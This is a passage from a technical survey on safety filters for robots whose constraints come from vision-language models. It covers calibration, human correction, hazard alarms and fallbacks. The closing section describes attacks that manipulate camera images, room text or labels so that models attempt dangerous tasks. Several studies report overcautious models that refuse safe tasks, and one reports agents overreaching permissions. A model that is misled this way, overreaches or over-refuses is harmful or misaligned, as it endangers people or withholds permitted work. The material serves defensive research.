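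This approach depends on learning the right answer afterwards, which is easier for object labels than for dangers. A robot that carries water safely past an unprotected laptop gets no sign that it has missed a hazard. *CoSMO* also begins with an empty list of labels. If no known label fits an object, the set is empty and the robot adds no semantic clearance. The robot therefore has the least protection when it meets a hazard for the first time.

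### Rare hazards

A rule can miss every pan of hot oil and still have an overall miss rate below 5% if those pans make up only one in a hundred hazards. Calibrating each type of hazard separately solves this if there are enough examples. Singh and colleagues calibrated each task separately, which requires at least 19 cases per task for a 5% limit on the error rate. With a common threshold, the ketchup task stayed within the limit in 71% of data splits. With separate thresholds, every task did so in at least 93% of splits, but the share of decisions that the robot executed fell from 80% to 74%.

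Designers can stage some rare events, as Kim and colleagues did with their 50 spills. This works if the staged cases are as hard to recognise as real ones. A fire risk arranged for a photograph may be much more obvious than a tea towel left near a hob.

No staged set covers a hazard that nobody thought of. Suppose a drone's alarm misses 5% of known failures, and a tenth of the failures in a new building are of a type it has never seen. If it misses all of those, its miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. For changes of any kind, Feldman and colleagues give a more general and looser limit:

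coverage ≥ 1 − ε − (N/(N + 1))(2d − d²)

Here d measures how far the distribution of failures has moved, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. With 25 stored failures and d = 0.1, the miss rate could reach 23%. The published formula has the inequality sign reversed. In simulation, the alarm's miss rate stayed close to its 5% target when the mix of collisions changed, as long as the data included both types. When the data lacked one type, the miss rate rose steeply as that type became more common.

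### A filter that changes where the robot goes

A safety filter can invalidate its own calibration because it keeps the robot out of states it would otherwise have reached. Feldman and colleagues showed this by using their alarm region as a constraint on the drone's controller. Collisions fell only from 52% to 32%, although the permitted miss rate was 10%. The controller kept the drone out of the marked region, so the new crashes happened just outside it, at the corners of the obstacles.

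Leaving the controller alone until its planned path entered the region, then steering the drone towards a recorded safe flight, worked better and reduced collisions to 14%. The alarm remains valid until it first goes off, because until then the drone flies exactly as it did during calibration. A CBF filter is closer to the version that failed, because it adjusts commands all the time.

Kim and colleagues ended each trial at the first intervention, so their 14% figure does not cover a robot that stops tilting the bottle and then tries again. Singh and colleagues' guarantee covers one decision at a time, and a refusal can lead the robot into situations that were rare in the calibration data.

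A designer can collect calibration episodes with the filter switched on, but the new data yield a new threshold, which changes the filter's behaviour again. Sundarsingh and colleagues avoid this loop by taking the worst mapping error over every cell, time and path in each calibration environment, so the guarantee holds whichever way the robot goes. In practice, they check a finite number of paths. They also assume that new environments come from the same distribution and that the robot's sensors detect everything within range. Taking the maximum makes the sets larger still, but this is the soundest of the designs for a robot with a safety filter.

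### Calibrating the inferred constraints

Very little work calibrates constraints inferred by a VLM, and no published study appears to do so for a judgement such as whether the space above a laptop is unsafe. *CoSMO* comes closest, but it calibrates object labels. The clearance for each label comes from the larger model or the person, and the proof assumes that this clearance is correct. *CPNav* (2026) calibrates a VLM's scores for navigation actions.

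*Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi et al., 2026) calibrates a VLM's predictions of how objects will move, such as a loose ceiling fixture that is about to fall. The method uses 1,000 simulated runs to calculate the margin needed around each predicted position to contain the object at every checked time in 95% of runs. A robot with this margin stayed safe in 149 of 150 test episodes, compared with 65 for a filter that used only the current positions. Without the margin, it stayed safe in 148, so nearly all of the improvement came from the predictions, and the test was too easy to show whether calibration helps. The method takes the list of relevant objects as given.

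A designer could combine the existing methods for the laptop problem. People would list the hazards in each of 99 homes without seeing the model's answers, and each home would get one score, based on the real hazard to which the VLM gave the lowest probability of "unsafe". The method for falling objects gives a missing prediction an infinite score, and a hazard that the detector overlooks could get one too. If five or more of the 99 homes contained such a hazard, the 95th smallest score would be infinite. The designer would then know that no threshold on the VLM's answers can reach a 5% error rate until the detector improves.

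## Asking people to confirm or correct constraints

Calibration can show that a model's answer is too uncertain to rely on, but not which answer is right. Someone in the room often knows, for example that the mug is full or that the "puddle" is only a reflection. A person can intervene at five points, and a mistake has different consequences at each:

| Intervention | Example | If the person is wrong or the program misunderstands |
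|---|---|---|
| Stating a constraint | "Stay off the rug" | The robot takes a needless detour |
| Confirming an inferred constraint | "Yes, the mug is full" | A wrong "no" removes a real constraint |
| Resolving an ambiguity | "I meant the blue rug" | The robot protects the wrong rug |
| Correcting the extent | "Not the whole room, only the mat" | Part of the area loses its protection |
| Withdrawing a constraint | "The floor is dry now" | Someone may slip, or the robot may skid |

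The system has to apply the person's answer to the filter's constraints, because a vision-language-action model (VLA) may ignore a prohibition in its instruction. OpenVLA did so in the one simulated scene that *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) covers.

In *No, to the Right* (2023), a study with 12 participants, people could redirect a moving robot arm with phrases such as "to the right" or "towards the blue marker". Unless the program also records a constraint from the correction, the robot may head for the place it was steered away from next time.

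### Correcting the extent of a region

Suppose a user has told a mobile robot to avoid the exercise station, and the detector has marked most of the room, as happened with vague wording in Santos and colleagues' home gym. The user looks at the map and says, "Not the whole room, only the mat." Three things have to change:

1. The constraint list. With Feng and colleagues' template, the program has to replace "exercise station" with "floor mat" in the existing entry. If it adds a second entry instead, the first one still closes the room. Santos and colleagues' system would have this problem, because its detector receives all the user's commands joined together, including the old one.
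2. The map. The program has to mark the mat and release the floor that only the old entry had closed. Santos and colleagues' update can only add regions. Feng and colleagues keep a separate map for each constraint, so a program can discard one map and recombine the rest. If there is also a spill in the room with its own entry, the floor around the spill stays forbidden.
3. The filter. As with an addition, only an HJ filter needs a lengthy update, but the delay is less dangerous here because the old value function is merely too cautious about the released floor. Starting the computation from the old values may leave some of that caution in place, so a fresh computation is better.

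The program should mark the mat before it releases the rest of the room, or the mat will briefly have no protection. It should also show the user the new outline before making either change, so that the user can catch a mistake. In Santos and colleagues' test, the area to protect included weights as well as the mat, and a literal reading of "only the mat" would open the floor around the weights to the robot.

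Pointing can define an area more precisely than words. *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment* (2019) describes a system in which the user draws a border on the floor with a laser pointer and then points to the side the robot must not enter. A screen shows the map, and the user says "save" or "cancel".

Hoang, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual Barriers in Augmented Reality for Safe and Effective Human-Robot Cooperation*, gave users a headset that displays barriers in the room, which they can move, resize and rotate by hand. The 13 participants finished faster with the headset than with an ordinary screen. The experimenter had to stop the robot once or twice per participant in the screen condition, but never in the headset condition. However, only the headset system also surrounded each user with a barrier that moved with them, so the study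 does not isolate the benefit of easier editing.

### What one correction implies about other objects

A user who wants to protect a laptop from coffee probably wants to protect a phone too. FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), uses a language model to make such inferences. After the correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds the laptop to the features the robot considers, generalises from laptops to all electronics, and removes a bowl that it classifies as irrelevant.

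In one study, 12 participants each typed corrections over five rounds per method while watching a simulated arm. They gave FLEX higher ratings for task performance, understanding of their intent and avoidance of unintended consequences than they gave a method that could only add features. The researchers chose the preference that participants had to convey, so the study tests how well people can communicate a known preference, not whether they notice hazards.

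FLEX learns preferences that a planner weighs against each other. In a safety filter, generalising could protect the phone before anyone mentions it. Removing features would be much riskier, since a remark about a laptop could delete an unrelated constraint. A filter could therefore generalise automatically but ask the user before removing anything. FLEX also doesn't account for how strongly a user feels, as when they say "stay even further away". Feng and colleagues' template could express this as a larger buffer.

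### Deciding when to ask

Feng and colleagues let the language model decide whether to ask the user for clarification. The user can then refine the instruction until the resulting constraint matches what they meant. The language model runs separately from the control loop, so the robot does not have to stop while it waits for an answer. But an unclear instruction provides no protection until the user answers, so the robot should meanwhile slow down or avoid everything the instruction might refer to.

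This approach works only if the model detects the ambiguity. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) instead introduced a calibrated rule for when to ask. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model assigns each option a probability, and the program keeps those above a threshold set by conformal prediction. If more than one option remains, the robot asks. For example, if a user tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave with a metal bowl and a plastic one present, the robot should ask which bowl the user means.

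In a test with a real arm sorting toy food, the target success rate was 75%. The robot completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Under a simpler rule with the same planning success, it asked at 72% of steps and in every trial. Calibration reduced the questions, but the robot still needed someone nearby in almost every trial. The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the text given to the model includes every relevant object.

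A clear answer does not help if the robot can't do what the user wants. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, therefore calibrate a check on the robot's possible movements:

1. The policy generates ten candidate movements, and a world model predicts the outcome of each.
2. A VLM describes the outcomes in words. The program merges identical descriptions and adds the option "none of the above".
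3. A second VLM, the verifier, estimates how well each option fits the instruction. The program keeps the options above a calibrated threshold.

If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks the user, rewrites the instruction using the answer and repeats the check. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to steer the arm and later learns from the recording.

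The verifier can be overconfident when all the candidate movements are alike. Suppose a user says, "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole," and all ten candidates lead to the right-hand hole. If prompted to choose directly, the verifier tends to pick that hole. Yuan and colleagues first have it list what the user might mean. If it assigns 85% to a right-handed user and 15% to a left-handed one, the 15% goes to "none of the above" because no candidate reaches the left-hand hole. With a 10% threshold, both options remain, so the robot asks the user.

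The researchers calibrated the verifier on 80 cases, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. They then tested a real arm that had to put a cup in one of two bins, with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions:

| Method | Success, clear instructions | Success, ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% |
| Uncalibrated verifier | 80% | 50% |
| Calibrated verifier with questions | 85% | 65% |
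| The same after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% |

The improvement from 50% to 65% is a difference of three trials out of 20, so its size is uncertain. The robot also needed less physical help. People intervened in 6% of time steps in the cup task, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its policy disagreed. In a harder task with a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%.

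These percentages count each question as a single time step, which may understate the burden on someone who has to come from another room to answer. The test instructions also came from the same list as the calibration instructions, and the method assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct.

Yuan and colleagues' questions are about the user's goal, but a safety filter could use the same rule with candidate constraints as the options. If one constraint remained, the filter would enforce it. If several remained, it could enforce all of them and ask which ones to drop. The robot can usually stay away from two rugs while it waits for an answer, whereas it couldn't put one cup in two bins. If only "none of the above" remained, the robot would stop and ask the person to mark the area.

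### Interruptions and habitual approval

Confirming even a small share of the model's answers becomes tiring. If 5% of the 222 answers for the table with 17 objects were uncertain, the robot would ask about 11 questions before clearing the table.

People who face too many questions stop reading them. The best evidence comes from studies of software agents that ask permission to act on a user's files and accounts. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with such agents. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make the action's effect clear.

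Replacing repeated questions with standing rules doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who supervised a simulated agent. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group decided whether to approve each action, while another set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The group with rules saw fewer prompts but blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

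The same rates may not apply to robots, because a person who can see a full cup moving towards their laptop may pay more attention than someone clicking through file permissions. But a designer should not treat repeated approval as proof that a constraint is unnecessary. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. The wording of the question can help, since "Allow the full cup above the laptop?" is much easier to judge than "Disable constraint 7?"

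Some users don't recognise the hazard. Six of Hoang and colleagues' 13 participants had never programmed a robot. About half of the 13 felt slightly safer from collisions when using the ordinary screen, although only the headset system protected them from the arm. The researchers suggest these participants were unaware of the danger. Such users may give a confident but wrong answer when asked whether a constraint is necessary.

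Corrections can also come too late to prevent a violation, as Santos and colleagues' timing test showed. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) analysed data from 120 participants who could intervene in a robot's movement at any time. Their first corrections came throughout the movement. The robot should therefore ask about serious hazards before it starts to move.

### Who may add or remove a constraint

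An unnecessary constraint usually just delays the robot, while wrongly removing one can leave a person or object unprotected. The system should therefore apply new constraints immediately, notify the user, and make them easy to undo. A new constraint may cause more than a delay if its region blocks the only exit or already contains the robot, but waiting for approval would not make either situation safer. The system should remove a constraint only after a person has seen which object will lose its protection and has explicitly agreed.

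This difference also determines what a model may do on its own. Wu and colleagues' inspection model can identify new constraints, which the system adds to its library. A model with that role can make the robot too cautious, but it can't remove a user's protection. But if nobody removes constraints, they accumulate until the robot can hardly move. Feng and colleagues limit the length of their list for this reason. When such a list is full, the program should ask the user which entry to drop, because automatically deleting the oldest entry could remove the most important one.

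People can also give conflicting instructions. If one resident closes the kitchen to the robot and another later asks it to fetch a glass from there, the request should not automatically override the restriction. The program can record who stated each constraint and allow only that person or the robot's owner to withdraw it. Until one of them does, the stricter instruction applies.

Removing constraints is safest when the removal is narrow. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for a robot that an operator controls through a headset. The operator selects one switch, and the program exempts only that switch from the constraints. The robot's tool must still stay at least 5 cm from the neighbouring switch and the walls. If the tool reaches this limit and the operator keeps pushing towards a forbidden object, the arm returns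 to its starting position. It moves again only after recalibration and an explicit command, so the same mistaken hand movement can't restart it. The robot operated the chosen switch in 10 of 12 rounds and never operated the neighbouring one.

A household robot could similarly offer to lift a constraint for one trip or only while the cup is empty. People seem willing to use such options. In the *Options, Not Clicks* study, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with an interface designed to offer them.

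### Noticing a missing constraint

Showing people what the robot has inferred makes correction easier. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) reports user studies, including one with 25 people online, in which participants needed fewer inputs to guide a robot when it showed them what it had learned. If a robot displays a map of its forbidden regions, a user can quickly see that a region covers the whole room instead of just a mat.

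If the model misses a region, the user sees nothing on the map to correct. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem in legal documents written with AI. A reader can look up a false citation, but can find an omitted precedent only by repeating the research. Likewise, the user can find a missing constraint only by looking around the room and thinking of every hazard, which the model was supposed to do.

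Some evidence suggests that people do not differ greatly in how often they catch omissions and errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only a quarter to a third of either. Physicians know what such a message should contain, whereas a robot's user may not know which constraints to look for. Even if users could notice both kinds of error equally easily, catching one in three would be far too few for human review to be the main protection against missed hazards.

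The display can make some omissions visible by also listing the objects that have no constraint. Before carrying water across a desk, the robot could show "laptop: keep clear", "phone: no restriction" and "books: no restriction". The user can then correct the entry for the phone without having to remember it. The list would still leave out any object that the detector missed. Outlining every detected object in the camera image would help the user notice these, because a tablet in view without an outline would stand out.

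## Detecting unforeseen hazards and falling back to a safe behaviour

A hazard that the model leaves out and the user overlooks never becomes a constraint. A model can still help if the robot uses it as an alarm that signals when something about the scene is wrong. Because the alarm doesn't have to pick a relation from a fixed list or mark a region, it can cover hazards for which the schema has no field, such as smoke coming out of an oven. But this signal does not define a barrier function h, so the designer has to pair the alarm with a fallback, a prepared safe behaviour such as stopping, retreating or landing, to which the robot switches when the alarm goes off.

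*EgoSafetyBench* (2026) tests VLMs as safety guards on 1,200 scenarios seen from a robot's viewpoint and labelled every half second. The models missed some kinds of hazard and misjudged scenes with misleading visual cues. An alarm also has to come early enough for the fallback to work.

### The distance covered while waiting

A robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 1 m during a two-second model call and, braking at 1 m/s², needs another 12.5 cm to stop. If a spill comes into view 1 m ahead as the call begins, the robot reaches it just as the answer arrives. During a twenty-second call, it would travel 10 m. The robot could stop for every call, but then it would never move if it queried the model continuously.

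A fast preliminary check shortens this distance. Suppose the check takes 0.05 s, after which the robot brakes to 0.1 m/s and waits for the slow model. It travels 2.5 cm during the check, 12 cm while braking and 16 cm at the lower speed, or about 30 cm in total by the time the slow model answers at 2 s. This helps only with hazards that stay in place, because a person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s still covers 2 m in those two seconds.

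### A fast detector and a slow reasoner

This arrangement comes from Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. Their main example is a delivery drone that has to land at a target. An object detector turns each camera image into a short text, and a small language model converts the text into an embedding e. The program compares e with the embeddings e_i of scenes recorded during normal flights. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is

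s = −max_i cos(e, e_i)

The score is high when no recorded scene resembles the current one. The alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold that 95% of the normal scenes stay below when each is compared with all the others. Object detection and embedding together take about 0.05 s on the drone's own computer.

An unfamiliar scene may be harmless. In a test with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground triggered the detector although it was irrelevant to the landing. A large language model therefore reads the description of the scene, reasons about the consequences, and either selects a fallback from a list or lets the drone continue. The model let the drone land despite the keyboard, but diverted it when another drone was on the landing site.

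The detector depends heavily on which scenes count as normal. In a driving simulator, a version that used image embeddings raised false alarms in 5% of normal scenes. This rose to 57% when its recordings of normal scenes came only from other routes, because the new streets looked slightly different. Embeddings of text descriptions did not have this problem, since streets with the same objects get similar descriptions.

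While the model's slow answer is pending, the drone must be able to reach every fallback on the list. Suppose it can land in a field or a car park, and the answer may take up to K control steps. A predictive controller plans a path to each site and requires both paths to start with the same K commands. The drone can then follow these commands without knowing which site the model will select. As the wait goes on, the controller shortens the shared part to the steps that remain. In practice the drone slows down and descends, because a fast drone would soon be unable to reach one of the sites.

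Sinha and colleagues prove that, if the answer arrives within K steps, the drone respects its physical limits throughout and reaches the chosen site within a fixed time. The drone reached the model's chosen site in all 500 simulated scenarios. It did so in only 23% of scenarios with a planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the delay, and in 15% with one that started planning only after the alarm.

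The 100% figure does not mean that the model chose well. In a separate test with written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Newer models probably do better, but the proof does not guarantee that any model will choose well.

The designer has to set the limit K from the slowest calls measured over the actual network. The simulation allowed 1.5 s for an answer, but on the real drone GPT-3.5 took 3.1 s on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 s. Sinha and colleagues do not specify what the drone should do if the answer is late. A reasonable rule is to choose a default fallback in advance and start it at the deadline, because the paths to the different fallbacks separate there and the others may become unreachable.

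### Preparing fallbacks before the alarm

In that system, engineers define the fallback sites by hand, and the path to a site takes account of physical obstacles but not of semantic hazards. A drone that avoids a blocked landing pad could fly close to a burning roof on its way to the field. FORTRESS, the system that Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, built to address both problems, does the slow work during normal operation:

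- A VLM looks for places that fit a general description, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and marks them in the image. The program uses depth measurements to convert them into positions and stores them as fallback goals.
- A reasoning model lists about ten ways in which things could go wrong in this environment, such as "Near Human", "High Temperature" or "Chemical Spill".
- The program computes an embedding for each of these failure modes and sets a threshold for how close a scene description may come to it.

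Each of these steps takes several seconds, and listing the failure modes takes up to 16 s. FORTRESS assumes that a separate monitor raises the alarm. The program then compares descriptions of nearby places with the failure modes, which takes 0.011 s, and plans a path to a stored goal, avoiding every place whose description is too similar to a failure mode. If it finds no safe path, it tries the next goal. Planning took 1.3 s on a small drone, so a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would cover another 64 cm before it had a path.

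The comparison with failure modes can detect dangerous combinations. In a room under construction, a four-legged ANYmal robot treated a person and a ladder as safe when they were apart, but matched a person on a ladder to the failure mode "Worker Injury".

A stored goal can become unsafe before the robot needs it. In simulated flights over a city, the drone therefore rechecked the scene as it approached and replanned if people or vehicles were on the roof. It produced safe plans in over 90% of cases. A version of Santos and colleagues' method that kept 4 m away from every detected object often found no path, because it avoided harmless objects as well as dangerous ones.

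### What calibration on safe scenes controls

FORTRESS measures the distance d between a description and a failure mode as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For each failure mode φ, the threshold comes from N descriptions of safe scenes:

Δ_φ = the largest δ for which at least (1 − α)N safe descriptions have d ≥ δ

A place counts as unsafe if its distance to any failure mode φ is below that mode's threshold, Δ_φ. With 100 safe descriptions and α = 0.05, Δ_φ is the sixth-smallest distance from those descriptions to φ, so each threshold wrongly flags at most five of the 100.

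This formula uses no dangerous scenes, so it cannot limit how many hazards the program misses. If the threshold for "High Temperature" is 0.40 and a tea towel on a hot hob has a distance of 0.45, the program misses it. If every real fire risk had a distance of 0.45, the program would miss them all, and the threshold would still be 0.40. Sinha and colleagues' 95% threshold has the same limitation. Limiting missed hazards requires calibration on dangerous examples, as explained earlier for conformal prediction.

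The limit on false alarms applies to each mode separately. With ten modes at 5% each, the program could flag half of all safe scenes if the false alarms never overlapped.

The ANYmal data show how much the missed hazards depend on the embedding model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two preceding columns.

| Embedding model | Hazards caught | Safe scenes passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
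| Qwen2 | 82% | 98% | 0.90 |
| Voyage AI | 59% | 87% | 0.73 |
| OpenAI | 51% | 82% | 0.66 |

The order was different on synthetic driving scenes, where OpenAI's model was the best of the three, with 0.90, and Qwen2 the worst, with 0.78. A designer therefore can't choose the embedding model from published scores or safe recordings, and needs dangerous examples from the robot's own surroundings.

Ganai and colleagues also asked reasoning models whether each ANYmal scene was safe. o4-mini detected every hazard, but it recognised only 70% of the safe scenes as safe and took 2.7 s per answer. The embeddings are much faster, but the best one missed 18% of the hazards. They are better suited to planning a path after an alarm than to detecting hazards on their own.

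### Reviewing each step before it happens

A robot arm at a table can often wait for an answer, so its actions can be reviewed one by one. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies robots whose planner is a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, contains 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. It covers harmful requests, unsafe plans, sudden events, injected instructions and hazards the robot must remember from an earlier task. In one task, the robot is lifting a dumbbell to put in a laundry basket when a cat jumps into the basket.

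Without protection, the six models tested caused actual or potential harm in 9% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and the setting. Potential harm included carrying a knife over someone's hand. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip.

LEASH places three gates between the planner and the robot. The task gate checks the user's instruction, the action gate checks each proposed action, and the commit gate checks steps that the robot can't undo, such as pouring or opening the gripper. At each gate, a model receives the current camera images and returns a safety score, and the program blocks the step unless the score is above a threshold. In the example with the cat, the plan was harmless when the robot started, but the commit gate can still prevent the robot from releasing the dumbbell.

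Rejecting an instruction ends the task. After any other rejection, the robot holds still while the planner re-examines the scene and proposes something else. This fallback would not work for a drone or a car, which can't pause in the middle of a manoeuvre.

Review speed matters even for a robot arm. In early tests, a general-purpose model took about 20 s per review, and a task needed ten or more reviews, which added over three minutes. Zhu and colleagues therefore use decision models, which answer a fixed question with a score or a choice instead of writing text.

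With LEASH, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate in simulation fell from 11.2% to zero in 276 runs, and that of GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 18.5% to 1.4%. On the real arm, Astra's rate fell from two in 13 runs to zero in 13. A true rate of about 20% could also produce that result, so the simulation is the stronger evidence. The gates do not check the arm's motion between reviews, so a safety filter would still have to keep the arm clear of a hand that appears while it is moving.

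### Letting old answers expire

A filter acts on the model's last answer until the next one arrives. If the model answers "a box" and a hand then reaches in, the filter still acts as if only the box were there. The filter could treat every object as a person, but then the robot might never get past a box in a narrow space.

A better solution is to make the hold distance, within which the robot may not approach an object, depend on the age of the answer. The filter keeps a probability p that the object is a person. Each answer sets it to a new value p₀, after which it drifts back towards a cautious default p_c:

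p(a) = p_c + (p₀ − p_c)e^(−λa)

Here a is the age of the answer, and λ determines how quickly its influence fades. The hold distance is the margin for a harmless object plus p(a) times the extra margin for a person.

Suppose the margin is 10 cm for a box and 60 cm for a person, p_c is 0.8, and an answer loses half its influence every second. Immediately after the answer "a box" (p₀ = 0), the hold distance is 10 cm. If no new answer comes, it grows to 30 cm after one second and 40 cm after two, and approaches 50 cm. After the answer "a person", it shrinks from 60 cm to 55 cm in the first second but never falls below 50 cm.

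An answer's age has to count from when the camera took the picture, not from when the answer arrived. If the model takes 2 s, its newest answer is already 2 s old on arrival, so the hold distance never falls below 40 cm. With a model that takes 0.4 s, the hold distance can fall to about 20 cm, which lets the robot pass closer to harmless objects without taking more risk.

The method also handles failed calls, as long as the program keeps counting the age of the old answer and never reads an empty or garbled reply as "no person". In a CBF filter, the growing distance acts like a moving boundary, so the barrier condition needs the extra term for change over time. In the example, the distance initially grows by 28 cm per second, and the robot may have to back away from a box that has not moved.

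### Choosing the fallback

Stopping is a good fallback for a wheeled robot on an empty floor, but not for one in a doorway during a fire. *EmbodiSafety*, by Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), tests whether models choose an appropriate response from six options: proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, proceed with added constraints, recover from a failure without help, or call a person. Recovery is correct only if the failure has done no irreversible harm and the robot has a feasible way to fix it. The benchmark has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images, all from generated videos.

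Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall. It chose the right type of response in about 72% of cases, but its whole answer, including the risk and the next action, was correct for only 56.1% of single images and 61.5% of sequences. With single images, it proceeded in only 4.6% of the cases where it should have intervened. It was more often too cautious, and did not proceed in 49.2% of the single-image tasks that were safe as they stood.

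A model can also identify a hazard correctly and still propose a poor remedy. In sequences that called for added constraints, GPT-6 Astra's proposed handling failed in 27.1% of the cases where it identified both the right response and the right risk. This favours Sinha and colleagues' approach, in which the model only selects from fallbacks that engineers have prepared and the controller has checked.

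Training can make models too cautious. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 examples, which raised their overall accuracy. On sequences, neither model proceeded after training when it should have intervened, but both restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks and handed over to a person more often when the robot could have recovered alone.

The fallback can also be a more capable policy. *AEGIS*, a 2026 system unrelated to Hu and colleagues' collision filter of the same name, monitors the internal activity of a small VLA and switches control to a stronger policy when it detects signs of trouble. This improved its main recovery measure by about five percentage points over comparable controls. The detector is specific to one VLA, so a designer who changes the policy must also retrain the detector.

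### Whether acting on an alarm helps

A detector can identify failures accurately and still make the robot worse at its task. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this by saving the complete state of a simulated robot at regular points and replaying each point many times, with and without an intervention. In one set of 66 failed runs by the VLA OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 contained a point from which continuing without intervention would have succeeded at least half the time. When the robot could also pause, lower and release any object it was holding, and pull back before trying again, the number rose to 34.

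The same manoeuvre can also make failures harder to recover from. With a deliberately weakened version of the policy, 51 of 87 failures were recoverable when the robot continued, compared with 41 when it used the manoeuvre. The robot also has to act early. In the first set, the median last recoverable point was step 64 of 220, even with the manoeuvre available, but a monitor designed to detect lack of progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

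The researchers then calculated whether it pays to stop and start again after an alarm. They counted the cost in resets and set the time of a typical successful run at a tenth of a reset. For 1,000 attempts with this monitor, their figures give the following balance:

- 137 attempts fail. The monitor detects about 121 of them and saves 87 steps each time, or 0.09 resets. The total saving is about 11 resets.
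- 863 attempts would succeed. Each false alarm among them costs about 1.24 resets, for the reset itself and the new attempt.

The saving therefore offsets about nine false alarms, or 1.01% of the successful attempts. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms, which required 78 resets. Even if a detector recognised every failure at the first step, the saving would offset false alarms in only about 3% of successful attempts.

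Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, the usual measures of detection favoured the monitor in 61 of 75 comparisons, but the cost calculation never favoured acting on its alarms over ignoring them. Acting on alarms did reduce costs in some tests with weakened policies, which failed more often.

These results do not justify removing alarms from a robot that can hurt someone. Every failure in the study was a run that exceeded its time limit, so an alarm could save only time. If each failure the monitor stopped would also have caused damage worth about 0.6 resets, it would break even despite its 7.25% false-alarm rate, and a ruined laptop costs far more than that. But the alarm has to come before the damage, and a monitor that waits for a lack of progress may go off only after the water has spilled. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' method could test this directly if the simulator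 included spills and breakages and counted the damage.

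## Protecting the constraint source from manipulation

Because the filter builds its safe set from the model's answers, anyone who can influence what the model sees or reads can influence the safe set. Possible routes include camera images, text in the room, spoken instructions and the labels that a detector passes on. None of them requires access to the robot's software, as UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) points out for text. A model that overlooks a laptop by accident may notice it in the next image, but an attacker may be able to cause the same mistake every time, at the moment when it does the most damage.

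### A wrong set, correctly enforced

Let C be the list of active constraints. The filter keeps the robot in the set

S(C) = {x : h_i(x) ≥ 0 for every constraint i in C}

The robot is physically safe only if S(C) contains no truly dangerous state. The invariance theorem guarantees that the robot stays inside S(C) for any list C that meets the theorem's conditions, even if someone has tampered with the list. Manipulation can change the list in three ways, illustrated here with the robot hand from the first section, which is 0.10 m from the laptop's region. The policy commands 0.5 m/s, and α(h) = 2h.

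- A constraint disappears. The filter has no inequality for the laptop, so the hand enters the space above it at 0.5 m/s.
- A constraint moves. If the boundary shifts 15 cm away from the hand, h is 0.25 m and the filter leaves the command unchanged. The hand crosses the true boundary at 0.3 m/s, with the barrier condition satisfied throughout.
- False constraints pile up. If the hand is 2 cm inside each of two overlapping regions on opposite sides, it has to retreat at 4 cm/s in both directions at once. No command satisfies both conditions.

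The filter's own records would not reveal the first two effects, because they show only violations of the constraints in the list.

False constraints can also remove protection. Agarwal and Raghunathan's program sends the policy's original command to the arm when the optimization problem has no solution, and enough false constraints would make it unsolvable. A constraint list with a maximum length has the same weakness if the program deletes old constraints to make room for new ones.

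### Measured effects

*Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) describes RoboSpoof, a test in which the robotics group Robocurve measured how much models depend on a truthful image. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, took turns controlling a real two-armed robot with three cameras. Each received five tasks that it should have refused, such as mixing bleach with ammonia. Robocurve ran 300 trials with normal images, 300 with blurred images and 300 with images altered to make the hazards look harmless.

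| Images | Dangerous tasks attempted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 | 88% |
| Altered | 291 of 300 | 97% |

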